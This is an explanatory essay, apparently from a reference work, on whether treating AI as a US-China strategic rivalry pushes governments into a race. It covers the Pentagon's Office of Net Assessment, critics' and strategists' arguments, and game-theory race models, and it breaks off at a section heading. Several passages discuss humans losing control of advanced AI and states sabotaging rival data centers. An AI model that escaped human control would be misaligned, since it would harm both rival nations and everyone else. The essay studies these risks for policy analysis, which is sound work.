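# Does treating AI as a long-term strategic competition push governments into a race?

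## Net assessment, competitive strategy and what counts as racing

Competitive-strategy framing means describing artificial intelligence (AI) chiefly as a long rivalry between states, above all the United States and China. It comes from defense analysis. Since the Cold War, analysts in Washington have studied military rivals by comparing both sides' strengths, weaknesses and trends over many years, and many now treat AI the same way. Critics argue that this framing pushes governments to race, which means speeding up AI development, loosening safeguards or refusing mutual limits because a rival might get ahead. They worry most about shared catastrophic risk, a danger that would harm both rivals whoever caused it, such as humans losing control of an advanced AI system. Defenders reply that a government has to know who is ahead, and by how much, before it can tell where it can safely hold back.

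The question has become pressing in 2026, as American officials and AI companies have argued openly about pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of the most advanced AI capabilities. According to *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*, an article in the online security magazine The Cipher Brief, US intelligence agencies called China the most capable competitor in AI in their annual threat assessment of 18 March, and judged that Beijing wants to displace the United States as global leader by 2030. In May President Trump went to Beijing with Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, for a summit that centered on AI and semiconductors. Officials can cite the threat assessment to argue for going faster or the summit to argue for a mutual limit, but neither event settles whether describing AI as a rivalry changes how governments act.

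### The Office of Net Assessment

A net assessment compares two rivals' capabilities, habits, trends and asymmetries over years to diagnose a competition before anyone prescribes policy. An asymmetry is a lasting difference between rivals, such as access to advanced chips, that makes the same move easier for one than for the other. A count of each side's submarines is a gross figure. It becomes a net one when the analyst also works out how well each side hunts the other's submarines, how each navy trains its crews and how both fleets are likely to change over the next ten years.

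For most of its history the method had one institutional home, the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment. *The Pentagon's Endangered Brain Trust* (2025) traces the office to a 1973 agreement between Secretary of State Henry Kissinger and Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger. The article is by Krepinevich, a former member of the office's staff, and is carried by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Kissinger and Schlesinger wanted independent assessments of the military competition with the Soviet Union. Each assessment was to cover the current state of the competition, its trends, US advantages and disadvantages, and the likely sources of problems and opportunities. Andrew Marshall, the founding director, had sketched the idea of a long-term competition with the Soviets in a 1972 paper. He led the office until January 2015.

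As director of net assessment, Marshall had broad formal duties. The Department of Defense Historical Office's *Department of Defense Key Officials* (2026), a register of senior posts, describes the director as principal adviser on net assessment to the secretary and deputy secretary of defense. A Pentagon directive charged the director with comparing the standing, trends and future prospects of American military capabilities and potential with those of other countries, to identify threats and opportunities. These duties did not include buying weapons or defending a budget. The role was kept separate from that work because the military services had programs to protect and would have liked assessments that supported them. Krepinevich recalls that Marshall told his staff to be "relentlessly skeptical" of conventional wisdom and to inform rather than please, and that the office sent its findings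 straight to senior leaders so that the bureaucracy could not block or dilute them.

The office had a small, powerful readership, about a dozen staff and a research budget of roughly $20 million. It produced classified studies of threats, trends and opportunities 20 to 30 years out, according to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth 'disestablishing' Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon's strategic analysis specialists*. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser (2025) reports that the office's influence often depended on the defense secretary's priorities and personal relationship with the director. Donald Rumsfeld, for example, relied heavily on Marshall in the early 2000s. This makes it harder to trace a government's behavior back to an assessment, since even a careful study may go unread.

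The office also separated diagnosis from prescription less cleanly in practice than the directive did. According to the Star-Advertiser, it developed inventive ways of fighting adversaries in addition to making comparisons. Some of its diagnoses covered rivals' intentions as well as their capabilities. In the 1990s, when most of Washington expected trade to turn China into a responsible member of the international community, the office's analysts concluded that China intended to build the means to overturn the American-led order. Krepinevich presents this as foresight, and later events give him considerable support, although he is a former insider arguing for the office's survival and he chose the example himself. An analyst who judges a rival's intentions decades ahead may be describing a coming competition, and may also be teaching senior officials to expect one.

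Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth abolished the office and the director's post on 13 March 2025. According to press reports from October 2025, he then restored the office with a reduced budget. The Department of Defense Historical Office listed the director's post among former positions in its April and August 2026 registers, so a smaller successor probably exists without the post that Marshall held.

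Hegseth's memo ordered a plan within 30 days for rebuilding the Office of Net Assessment in line with his priorities. Bertuca's *Hegseth to restructure Office of Net Assessment* (2025) reported that, according to the Pentagon's spokesman, the decision would focus resources on the most pressing security challenges. A month earlier, Senator Chuck Grassley had complained that the office was wasting money and not doing its job, and had asked for information about the net assessments it had produced since 2007. *Lights Out at the Office of Net Assessment* (2025), a commentary from RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies, attributed the closure at least partly to politics. It argued that without long-range study of Chinese strategy, Washington runs a higher risk of miscalculation and of a conflict that escalates. On that view, net assessment helps restrain a race. The commentary offers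 this as a forecast and cites no case in which an assessment stopped an escalation. It also says the closure will strengthen China's position in future confrontations, so its writer plainly sees no tension between competing hard and assessing soberly.

### From comparison to race

Much of the disagreement over AI comes from confusing several different ideas. Net assessment compares a state's strengths and weaknesses with those of its rivals. A competitive strategy uses that comparison to plan how to set one's lasting strengths against a rival's lasting weaknesses over a long peacetime rivalry. Competitive-strategy framing is more a way of talking in public than a way of planning. It treats rivalry between states as the main fact about AI, ahead of, for example, its medical uses or its accidents. Race framing is the narrower claim that AI is a contest with a finish line, which one state will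 win and the others will lose. The sentences below illustrate each idea and are not quotations.

| Mode | An example sentence about AI |
|---|---|
| Net assessment | "American firms have better access to advanced chips, Chinese firms add electric power faster, and both differences will probably last five years." |
| Competitive strategy | "The United States should use its advantage in chips to make China spend heavily on catching up." |
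| Competitive-strategy framing | "AI is above all the next chapter of the rivalry between Washington and Beijing." |
| Race framing | "The first country to build the most capable AI wins, and second place is worth nothing." |

Someone can accept the sentence about chips and power and reject the other three. Moving from the other three to that one is harder, because the belief that second place is worthless makes the exact size of the gap look unimportant and any slowing look reckless. In a rivalry without a finish line, a government can weigh the loss of a few months against other harms, including an accident, but if a finish line is near, those months may decide the outcome.

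Actual writing mixes the modes. The article in The Cipher Brief has a race in its title but contains a fair amount of ordinary net assessment. It argues that having models a few months ahead of the other country's hardly matters to a military, because armed forces need years to turn AI into a battlefield advantage. Marshall's office was there to make this sort of judgment about organizational habits. The article also quotes a security researcher, Carlos Perez, who warns that China runs models it has not released, so the real gap could be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest. As a diagnosis, all this would support patience about model releases and more attention to how armies adopt technology. The article instead concludes that Washington must move faster, which follows from its race framing rather than from its comparison of the two countries.

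Rivalry language can also appear without a race. Chalfant (2026), in *Debatable*, collected reactions to the Trump administration's January 2026 national defense strategy, which covers military policy in general. The strategy lists deterring China among its priorities but says the goal is "not to dominate China". Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, praised the document and called rebuilding the defense industry a mission on the scale of the Manhattan Project "to beat China". He thus treated a statement of limited aims as a call to win. Classifying documents by whether they use race framing will miss how officials and legislators retell them.

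### What counts as racing

The mechanism critics most fear is the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe and prompt it to respond in kind. Suppose the United States trains a powerful model to find holes in its own computer networks. The same model can find holes in Chinese networks. Chinese officials cannot see American intentions and have to plan for the worse case, so they fund a similar model. American officials then take the Chinese program as proof that their own was necessary, even though neither government wanted to attack. The dilemma depends on defensive and offensive steps looking alike from outside and on each side doubting the other's assurances, so it weakens when inspection or long experience removes either condition. It is a poor description of cases where one state does mean to dominate the other, because reassurance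 would not change that state's conduct.

"Racing" covers three kinds of conduct, and they need separate evidence.

Faster development is the easiest to observe. Researchers can count government spending, the computing power that firms devote to training, the time between model releases, and the deadlines that officials set. It is also the easiest to misread, because companies speed up for profit whatever Beijing does. Moving faster also doesn't always lengthen a lead, because followers benefit from staying close behind the leader, for instance by training on its outputs or reusing its methods. This is called drafting, and when it is strong, a leader that accelerates also speeds up its followers.

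Weaker safeguards are harder to identify. Evidence would include a repealed testing rule, a shorter review before release, or a safety requirement that officials waive for military systems. The titles and number of oversight bodies can mislead. A separate Breaking Defense report on a Pentagon reorganization describes a memo that replaced three overlapping oversight bodies with a single "Action Group" under the department's chief technology officer. That left fewer oversight bodies, but the three were a steering group, a working group and a council for innovation policy, and their names suggest their role was more to coordinate projects than to inspect and stop them. Merging them probably made decisions faster. Whether it made any AI system less safe depends on who tested the systems before and after.

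When a government refuses mutual limits, it leaves a diplomatic record, such as talks it declined to join or inspection proposals it rejected. Silence is harder to interpret, since the government may have received no offer worth answering. Even a government with no wish to win may reject a limit because it could not verify the other side's compliance.

Under the definition, these kinds of conduct count as racing only if fear of a rival's progress explains them. Researchers can observe the conduct but must infer the motive. The three kinds also don't always occur together. A government can spend more on AI and tighten its tests in the same year, or keep strict rules at home while refusing every treaty. A study that measures only spending would count the first government as racing and miss the second.

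### The causal chain and its confounder

The claim that framing AI as a national rivalry causes racing combines three claims. The first is that people who hear this framing form different beliefs, for example that China will not keep to an agreement or that a short delay would be fatal. The second is that officials with those beliefs make different decisions about speed, safeguards or limits. The third is that those decisions change what the rival government does. Experimenters can test the first by randomly assigning people to read different descriptions of AI and measuring their beliefs afterward. Testing the second requires documents and dates that show what officials thought before they chose and what other reasons they had. Testing the third means finding out whether Chinese plans changed after American moves or were already in place.

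The effects along this chain multiply, so several modest effects can produce a very small one. Suppose, using invented figures, that race language raises the probability that the deciding official believes delay would be fatal by 0.10, that this belief raises the probability of a decision to accelerate by 0.20, and that an American acceleration raises the probability of a Chinese one by 0.50. If race language works only through this path and the effects do not vary from case to case, it raises the probability of a Chinese acceleration by 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.01, or one percentage point. A strong result in a survey experiment would be evidence only about the first effect, that of race language on belief.

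Small effects can grow through feedback, because a Chinese acceleration gives American commentators fresh reason to talk of a race, and the cycle repeats. If each cycle returns a fraction $g$ of the push that started it, the total effect over many cycles is the original push multiplied by $1/(1-g)$. At $g = 0.01$ the feedback adds about 1%, and at $g = 0.5$ it doubles the effect. When $g$ reaches 1 the formula no longer applies, and the process keeps growing until an outside constraint, such as money or electricity, limits it. Critics who speak of a spiral are in effect claiming that $g$ is large, which one can doubt while still thinking that framing adds some speed.

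The main obstacle to testing any of this outside the laboratory is that the rivalry itself is a confounder, because it can produce both the race language and the acceleration. If China intends to displace the United States as the leading AI power by 2030, as the American intelligence agencies concluded, American officials have a reason to describe AI as a contest and a separate reason to speed up. Race language and acceleration would then rise together in years of tense relations, even if the language had no effect. The same problem weakens evidence about the rival's response, because Chinese officials may be responding to the rivalry rather than to anything Washington has just done. Causation can also run backward, because officials who have already chosen to accelerate, perhaps for industrial reasons, may then cite China as the justification.

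Separating the effect of framing from the effect of rivalry requires cases where only one of them changes. A rough example is January 2026, when the defense strategy that disclaimed any wish to dominate China came out and Hegseth signed an AI Acceleration Strategy for the Pentagon. Softer language about China coincided with a push for faster military AI, which is weak evidence against the idea that official tone about China governs the speed of AI programs. The evidence is weak because the defense strategy concerned the whole military balance, the acceleration strategy may have used race language itself, and officials had presumably drafted both long before they appeared.

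## The argument that rivalry framing causes racing, and the strategists' reply

The critics' case goes back to *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, a short conference paper by two Cambridge researchers, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018). They distinguished the risks of describing AI as a race from the risks of an actual race, and argued that either could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and governance and make conflict more likely. They also conceded that the rhetoric partly reflected events, since companies were competing for a small pool of researchers and China had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI. Talk and competition were growing together from the start, which makes their effects hard to separate. Still, the distinction allows critics to argue that race talk does harm even when nobody is racing.

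Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh took that position in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, a 2025 essay published in a 2026 volume. He challenges the story that China is racing the United States to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, in order to dominate the world permanently. He concludes that people and organizations associated with the United States invented and spread almost all of it. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, whose writer has worked with him on a related paper, he calls the fiction dangerous partly because it could be self-fulfilling, since Beijing may start racing if Washington acts as though it already is.

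"Fiction" here refers only to the idea of a race to superintelligence. China can want to lead the world in industrial robots, cheap models and AI exports without trying to reach superintelligence first. So the American intelligence agencies could be right that Beijing wants to displace the United States by 2030, even if China is not racing to superintelligence. Much of the disagreement over whether there is a race comes from people using "race" for both contests.

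### Three dangers of a race to superintelligence

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) give the fullest recent statement of the critics' case in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. They argue that if a country races to build it, its rival may overtake it, the race may provoke a war, and humans may lose control of what they build.

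Rendall and colleagues expect a race to speed up the automation of weapons and shorten the time leaders have to think in a crisis, perhaps until some state lets software decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. AI is also harder to count than missiles, so two governments can look at the same models and data centers, each decide that it is ahead, and enter a confrontation expecting to win. A government may also fear that its rival's AI will soon be able to find its submarines and mobile launchers. James Fearon, a political scientist they cite, thinks countermeasures would defeat even a superintelligence that tried to find these weapons. Rendall and colleagues answer that the fear alone could make a state quick to fire.

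The new danger, in their view, is loss of control. Building AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier than building it safely, so a race rewards developers who skip safety work. A race also encourages secrecy and leaves less time for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. When developers disagree about what is safe, the least cautious one determines the risk for everyone.

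Some of the three dangers support the critics better than others. A strategist can use the danger of being overtaken to argue for racing, since the chance of losing is usually a reason to go faster. Rendall and colleagues reply that China does not yet appear to be racing, so an American push might create the competitor it was meant to beat. Their argument therefore depends on how Beijing would react, and they claim only that China "may feel compelled" to join. The danger of losing control depends much less on Beijing. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reproduces a passage arguing that the existing AGI race is mostly between American companies. If so, one of those companies could lose control of a system even if China did nothing, and dropping the talk of rivalry with China would leave much of that danger in place.

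Their account of war gives a reason for net assessment. If governments may go to war because they misjudge the balance of AI power, then a careful, skeptical comparison of the two sides should make war less likely.

### What competitive strategists propose

Thomas Mahnken, who worked in Andrew Marshall's office early in his career, has written some of the fullest accounts of competitive strategy since the Cold War and edited the 2012 collection *Competitive Strategies for the 21st Century*. He describes competitive strategy as using military power in peacetime to shape a rival's choices, through what a state buys, deploys and practices with. In his account, planners must focus on a particular opponent that has its own plans, and expect it to react. They must also recognize that budgets, bureaucracies and habits constrain both sides, and that the timing of a move can matter as much as its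 size.

On this account, a strategy succeeds if the rival ends up making choices that suit the strategist, and total effort is a poor measure of that. A program that costs its owner more than it costs the rival is a bad competitive strategy even if it produces the best weapon in the world, so the approach gives governments a reason to stay out of some contests. If Chinese firms could copy each new American model within a few months, an American planner in this tradition would ask whether the next big training run would bring a lasting advantage, or whether the money would be better spent on electricity supply or on teaching officers to use existing models.

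Defenders of competitive-strategy framing base their reply to the critics on this way of thinking. They say that comparing two rivals does not commit anyone to a policy. A government can use the asymmetries between itself and a rival to find where it would lose little by holding back, which is where its advantage is large and hard to copy. Refusing to study a rival does not change the rival's plans, they argue, and a government that has not studied its rival will overreact when surprised. A competitive strategy can also include limits that bind both sides, if those limits leave the strategist better off than an open contest would.

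*Superintelligence Strategy*, which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published in March 2025, is the best-known attempt to put that last point into practice for AI. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. Their strategy has three parts:

- Deterrence. They expect states to sabotage any rival that makes a bid for sole control of superintelligence, by cyberattack at first and in the extreme by bombing its data centers. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, and think fear of sabotage would discourage everyone from making the bid.
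- Nonproliferation. Governments would track advanced chips and guard the weights of powerful models, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that terrorists could not get hold of either.
- Competitiveness. The United States would build up its own strength, for instance by making more advanced chips at home.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang accept the rivalry between the United States and China but reject the race that many people think follows from it. They oppose a crash government program to build superintelligence because, they argue, China would notice it and respond. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a congressional advisory body, had recommended such a "Manhattan Project-like program" in 2024. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote with approval, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang warn that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather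 than fall behind, and that if several powers took that risk, they would be playing "global Russian roulette".

Deterrence is the weakest part of the strategy. Rendall and colleagues note that nobody knows whether cyberattacks could stop a large AI program, and they find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over what looks like harmless research. They accept that a government might take the risk if it could see its rival's AI improving itself very rapidly. The threat is therefore least believable early on, when it would be easiest to carry out.

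Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a more ambitious case for a lead in June 2024. He argued that the United States should compete fiercely because a healthy lead would let it "cash in" some months of it for extra safety work at the critical moment. This is the most concrete form of the strategists' point about asymmetry, and the arithmetic works, since a developer nine months ahead can spend three on testing and still be first. Rendall and colleagues object that the argument assumes that China would not strike while the lead was opening up, that an American monopoly on superintelligence would not end in dictatorship at home, and that the American government would want to use its lead for safety. They see little sign that the Trump administration wants to use a lead this way. A lead leaves time for caution, but someone still has to choose it, and the people who fought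 hardest for the lead may be the least willing to give any of it up.

### A danger that belongs to neither side

The critics' case contains three claims that are easily confused. One is that a comparison between two countries leaves out dangers that belong to neither. The critics reason that such a comparison assigns everything it measures to one country or the other, while a loss of control over AI would harm both, whoever caused it. They add that officials who plan from the comparison give little weight to what it leaves out.

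The way governments already measure AI gives the first premise some support. Chatham House, a London think tank, examined the indexes that rank countries by their readiness for AI. One of them, from the consultancy Oxford Insights, gives ten indicators equal weight, so having a national AI strategy counts as much as the whole population's internet use. Some governments have made it official policy to climb these rankings. Rankings of this kind don't measure the risk of an accident that would hurt everyone, and it is hard to see how they could, because every country would get the same score. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, a literature review by He and Heeks, finds that the rivalry framing comes largely from officials and commentators who regard AI's dual civilian and military use as key to national security and to a contest of ideologies.

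Strategists can answer that a net assessment does more than rank the two sides. It also covers how they interact, including how they might harm each other by accident. An analyst could compare how well American and Chinese laboratories secure their models and how quickly each government would learn of a serious failure, and ask whether the two governments could talk to each other during one. *Superintelligence Strategy* shows that people who think in terms of rivalry can put loss of control near the center of their analysis. An earlier paper led by Hendrycks, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), compared the AI race to the nuclear arms race and argued that racing may serve each participant's short-term interests while leaving humanity worse off.

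That example shows that a two-player comparison can include shared danger, but not that most do. The strategists' reply also doesn't address a practical difficulty. Analysts can express a lead in months, but they have no agreed unit for the probability of losing control. Officials will tend to trust the measured lead over the unmeasured risk, even if an assessment mentions both. The critics are probably right about the scorecards and slogans that most officials see, but wrong to blame the comparison of rivals itself.

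### Mutual limits and relative gains

The critics also claim that rivalry makes any mutual limit look like a loss. They argue that rivals judge an outcome by the gap between them and that a limit nearly always sets the leader back more than the follower, so the leader will refuse even a limit that would make it safer.

Political scientists have a simple way to write this down. Joseph Grieco proposed in 1988 that a state values an agreement at

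$$U = V - k(W - V)$$

where $V$ is its own gain, $W$ is the other side's gain, and $k$ measures how much it minds the other side gaining more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a joint cap on the largest training runs would spare each country a risk worth 10, and would also shift 3 points of advantage from the United States to China. The American gain is then 7 and the Chinese gain 13, and the cap is worth $7 - 6k$ to Washington. With $k = 0$ it is worth 7. At $k = 1$ it is still worth 1, and it only becomes a loss once $k$ passes about 1.17. If the cap held both sides back equally and shifted no advantage, it would be worth 10 to Washington at every value of $k$.

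So the claim is too strong as critics usually put it. Rivals can accept a limit that keeps the gap between them the same, and they can accept an uneven one if it removes a big enough danger. But suppose a government leaves the shared danger out of its calculation, as it would if it planned from a scorecard with no row for accidents. The cap then gives Washington −3 and Beijing +3, so its value to Washington is $-3 - 6k$, which is negative however little Washington cares about relative gains. Most of the damage that critics blame on rivalry in this case comes from overlooking the shared danger.

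Race framing can make $k$ very large, because it makes a small shift in advantage outweigh everything else. Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* describes the Trump administration's July 2025 plan, "Winning the AI Race", as treating AI this way, with one finish line and one victor. Hostility toward the other country itself can have the same effect. *Yellow Techno-Peril*, an article in the journal Big Data & Society, argues that much American writing presents China and the West as opposed civilizations, and that this rules out cooperative alternatives before anyone examines them. A reader who believes such writing would object to a treaty because the other party is China, however well it was drafted.

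Each side can point to an example from American politics. Transformer reports that when Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists on Capitol Hill in 2026 to call for international cooperation on AI, conservatives accused him of schmoozing with Chinese officials. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other country set the global standard. These reactions fit the critics' claim well. Yet within about a week the Wall Street Journal reported that Washington and Beijing were considering official talks on AI, with Bessent leading them. Rivalry talk evidently made cooperation more embarrassing to defend in public, but it did not stop Bessent from preparing to negotiate.

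A government may also refuse limits for reasons that have little to do with framing. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) argues that traditional arms control suits AGI badly and proposes alternatives such as an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses. Officials who share that view could turn down a treaty without caring about relative gains. To blame rivalry framing for a refusal, then, critics need to show that the government would have accepted the same terms from a country it did not regard as a rival.

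The strategists' reply also has a weakness. They say that a competitive strategy can include limits, and *Superintelligence Strategy* includes some, but these fall mostly on terrorists and on anyone who tries to seize sole control. The United States could accept both without giving up much that it plainly wants to keep. A limit that reduced the leader's lead would be a harder test of their claim.

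### Rivalry as a license to accelerate

The third claim is about justification. Critics argue that governments and companies would normally have to defend decisions such as skipping a safety test or blocking a regulation, but that citing a rivalry is enough to end the discussion. They also argue that without that justification, some of those decisions would have gone the other way. Only this last premise is causal, and it is the hardest to prove.

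Nobody seriously disputes that companies cite competition with China to oppose regulation. Transformer traces the argument to 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American innovation in areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models, and told Californians the bill would let China take the lead. Samm Sacks of New America, a Washington think tank, calls it an open secret that one can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". The legal scholars Arbel and Tokson, writing in Lawfare, found the same appeal to China in the campaign for a moratorium on state AI laws.

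All this shows that lobbyists expect the argument to work, but not that it does. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, for example, but the reasons he gave were about the bill's design. Sir Lawrence Freedman, a historian of war, argues in an anthology from Cambridge's Bennett School (2026) that domestic pressures can lock states into competitions as much as genuine strategic need can. If the pressure to accelerate comes mainly from companies that want customers and fewer rules, those companies would push for it even without a Chinese rival, using a different slogan.

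A bigger problem for the critics is that US officials have used the same rivalry to justify opposite policies. The Biden administration invoked it to restrict China's access to advanced chips. Under Trump, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser at the time, invoked it to argue that Chinese AI should run on American chips, and the administration has allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take these sales as a sign that the United States has not consistently adopted a racing posture. Since rivalry can be used to argue for both selling and withholding chips, it can't explain why a government chose one over the other. It may still explain decisions such as dropping a safety rule, because hardly anyone cites competition with China as a reason to test models for longer.

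One could argue, however, that rivalry is a reason for caution. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) warns that relaxed standards will leave the American military and critical infrastructure with unreliable AI, and give adversaries weaknesses to exploit. On that view, a government that took the rivalry seriously would test its AI more rigorously. This helps the strategists, but it also raises the question of why officials who talk constantly about China so seldom draw that conclusion. The critics answer that the talk serves other purposes.

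Strategists reply that diagnosing a competition is different from prescribing a race, and logically they are right. A post from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, shows how people slip from one to the other. People who say winning the race is vital use that claim to excuse moving fast despite great harm to others. They also use it to excuse not trying to coordinate, since they presume the other players will never stop. Both excuses assume that going fast is each player's best selfish move. That many people are going fast doesn't prove this, because they may all be mistaken. A sober assessment should test the assumption, for example with the race models that economists and political scientists have built.

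The people who describe AI as a strategic rivalry sometimes also urge governments to compete harder. In January 2025, less than two months before *Superintelligence Strategy* came out, Alexandr Wang bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the new president that America "Must Win the AI War". Schmidt had earlier chaired a national commission that called for a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's spending on AI. Neither fact refutes the strategy they later published. But far more officials will have seen the advertisement than have read the strategy's argument against a crash program, and the critics are concerned with the messages that reach officials.

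### When an assessment provokes and when it deters

Whether a hard-headed assessment starts a race also depends on the rival who sees its results. Robert Jervis gave the standard account of this in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), which contrasts two models of how states come into conflict and shows that they lead to opposite advice.

The spiral model describes a security dilemma between two states that both mainly want to be safe. Each is sure the other knows it is peaceful, so it takes the other's arming as proof of hostility. Firmness makes the conflict worse, and concessions can calm it. The usual example is Europe before 1914. In the deterrence model, one state wants to take something from the other and is watching for weakness. Firmness stops it, but it reads a concession as a sign that more demands will succeed. The usual example is the 1930s, when Britain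 and France gave way to Hitler and he demanded more.

Jervis argues mainly that neither the spiral model nor the deterrence model is true in general. Which one applies depends largely on what the rival wants, and a government that applies the wrong one makes its own situation worse. Critics and strategists tend to take China's aims for granted. Rendall and colleagues think China is not yet trying to reach superintelligence first. If they are right, the spiral model applies to the contest for superintelligence, and an American sprint would frighten a country that could otherwise have been left to its own plans. Aschenbrenner assumes the Chinese government would use superintelligence to dominate if it could, and under the deterrence model such a government has to be beaten or stopped. China can also fit different models in different disputes. It may want only security when it comes to superintelligence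 and still want to change the status quo over Taiwan, where factories make a large share of the world's advanced chips. An assessment that assumes China has the same aim in both disputes will probably be wrong about one of them.

Rivals react to what they can see, mainly public statements, budgets, deployments and export rules, rather than to secret assessments. Sacks told Transformer about a meeting in Shanghai in the summer of 2025, just after the White House published its AI plan. A Chinese participant said that the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is a single secondhand remark, but it suggests that American language can contribute to the spiral by weakening the people in Beijing who would have argued for restraint, a mechanism that Jervis's diagrams of states leave out.

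Jervis's two models imply that firmness is likely to deter, as strategists hope, when the rival actually wants the forbidden thing, the threat is tied to one recognizable act, and the rival can be confident of being left alone if it refrains. Firmness is likely to provoke when the rival mostly wants safety, or when the measures would hurt it whatever it did. A declared aim of "global dominance" cannot reassure China that it will be left alone, because no Chinese concession short of permanent inferiority would satisfy that aim.

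*Superintelligence Strategy* does better, since its threat applies only to a bid for sole control, and to the United States as much as to China. The difficulty is that a data center training an ordinary commercial model looks much like one training a superintelligence. A government could sabotage the wrong one, or its preparations for sabotage could look like preparations for an attack. Without some way to inspect data centers, a threat meant to deter could easily start the spiral.

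Rivals can sometimes reassure each other while still competing. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon. Rendall and colleagues suggest sharing solutions to alignment in the same way, since no state wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. A competitive strategist can accept this without revising the theory, provided the shared methods don't also make the rival's models more capable. This condition may be hard to meet, because techniques that make a model follow its makers' intentions often make it more useful too.

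### What evidence each side would need

The critics' argument is weakest on what governments would have done without the rivalry framing. To show that a two-player comparison hides shared dangers, critics would need evidence that officials or analysts given the same facts about AI put less weight on loss of control when those facts came in the language of rivalry. The best evidence that the framing discourages mutual limits would be a government that rejected a verifiable offer that left the gap between the two countries unchanged, though it had accepted similar terms from a friendlier state. To show that rivalry licenses acceleration, critics would need internal records of a particular decision in which a safeguard had support until someone raised China. Speeches and advertisements can't supply this evidence, however many there are.

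Strategists also need evidence for their position, though they seldom acknowledge it. They say that knowing the size of a lead shows where restraint is safe. If so, governments that believe they are well ahead should test more, release more slowly or accept more limits than governments that believe the contest is close, and they should do so even more when a new assessment shows a larger lead than they thought. One documented case in which officials read a comparison and decided that they could safely slow down would help the strategists more than another argument that diagnosis and prescription are logically distinct. If safeguards stay the same or shrink as leads grow, the comparisons are not having the effect strategists claim, even when the figures are right. Strategists would also have to show that the rival held back because of American firmness, which means first showing that it had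 wanted to go further.

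## What game-theory models say about enmity, leads and information

Game theory studies choices in which each player's best move depends on what the others do. Since 2013 researchers have used it to work out when competitors in AI would give up safety for speed. Many of their models build on *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a short technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The critics' main claim and the strategists' main claim can each be expressed as a claim about a single number in that model.

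### A leader, a follower and a margin of safety

In the model, each team has some level of AI-building capability and picks a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works as intended with probability $s$, where $s$ is the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0 and a safe win by the other team at $1-e$. The number $e$, called enmity, is how much a team dislikes a safe win by the other. At $e=0$ a team values a safe win by either team equally, and at $e=1$ it finds the other's safe win as bad as a disaster.

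Now take two teams that know each other's capability exactly, with the leader ahead by $d$. Suppose the leader picks safety $s$. The follower can overtake only by going below $s-d$. If it goes just below, it wins, its AI works with a probability of almost exactly $s-d$, and that is also its expected payoff. If it stays behind, the leader wins and succeeds with probability $s$, which is worth $(1-e)s$ to the follower. So the follower undercuts only if

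$$s-d > (1-e)s$$

which rearranges to $es > d$, or $s > d/e$. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing the race, so it sets its safety at $d/e$, or at 1 if $d/e$ is larger than 1. The probability of disaster is then $1-d/e$. Neither team can do better by changing its own choice alone, a situation that game theorists call a Nash equilibrium.

A lead of 0.2 means that the follower has to run 20 percentage points less safely than the leader to draw level. If $e=1$, the leader can afford a safety level of only 0.2, and the risk of disaster is 80%. If $e=0.25$, it can afford 0.8, and the risk falls to 20%. The formula gives these risks for other leads:

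| Lead $d$ | $e=1$ | $e=0.5$ | $e=0.25$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 60% | 20% |
| 0.4 | 60% | 20% | 0% |

In these terms, critics of rivalry framing say that it raises $e$, and its defenders say that a government which knows $d$ can tell how much safety its lead allows. Risk depends only on the ratio $d/e$, so doubling the lead reduces risk as much as halving the enmity. Suppose a government announces a bid for dominance that increases its lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but also raises enmity from 0.5 to 0.75. The ratio is still 0.4, so the risk stays at 60% despite the larger lead.

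Armstrong and colleagues give both teams the same enmity, but only the follower's appears in the inequality above, because the leader is going to win anyway. If the United States is ahead, the danger in this simple case depends on how bad Beijing thinks an American win would be. American hostility toward China matters only as far as it makes Beijing more afraid of that win. This gives some weight to the Chinese participant in Shanghai who complained about the White House plan's language of global dominance, since that language describes what losing would mean for the follower.

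The leader in this model also uses its entire lead for safety, because it gains nothing from winning by a wider margin. Rendall and colleagues doubted that real governments would do this, and the mathematics does not resolve that doubt.

### What happens when both sides know the score

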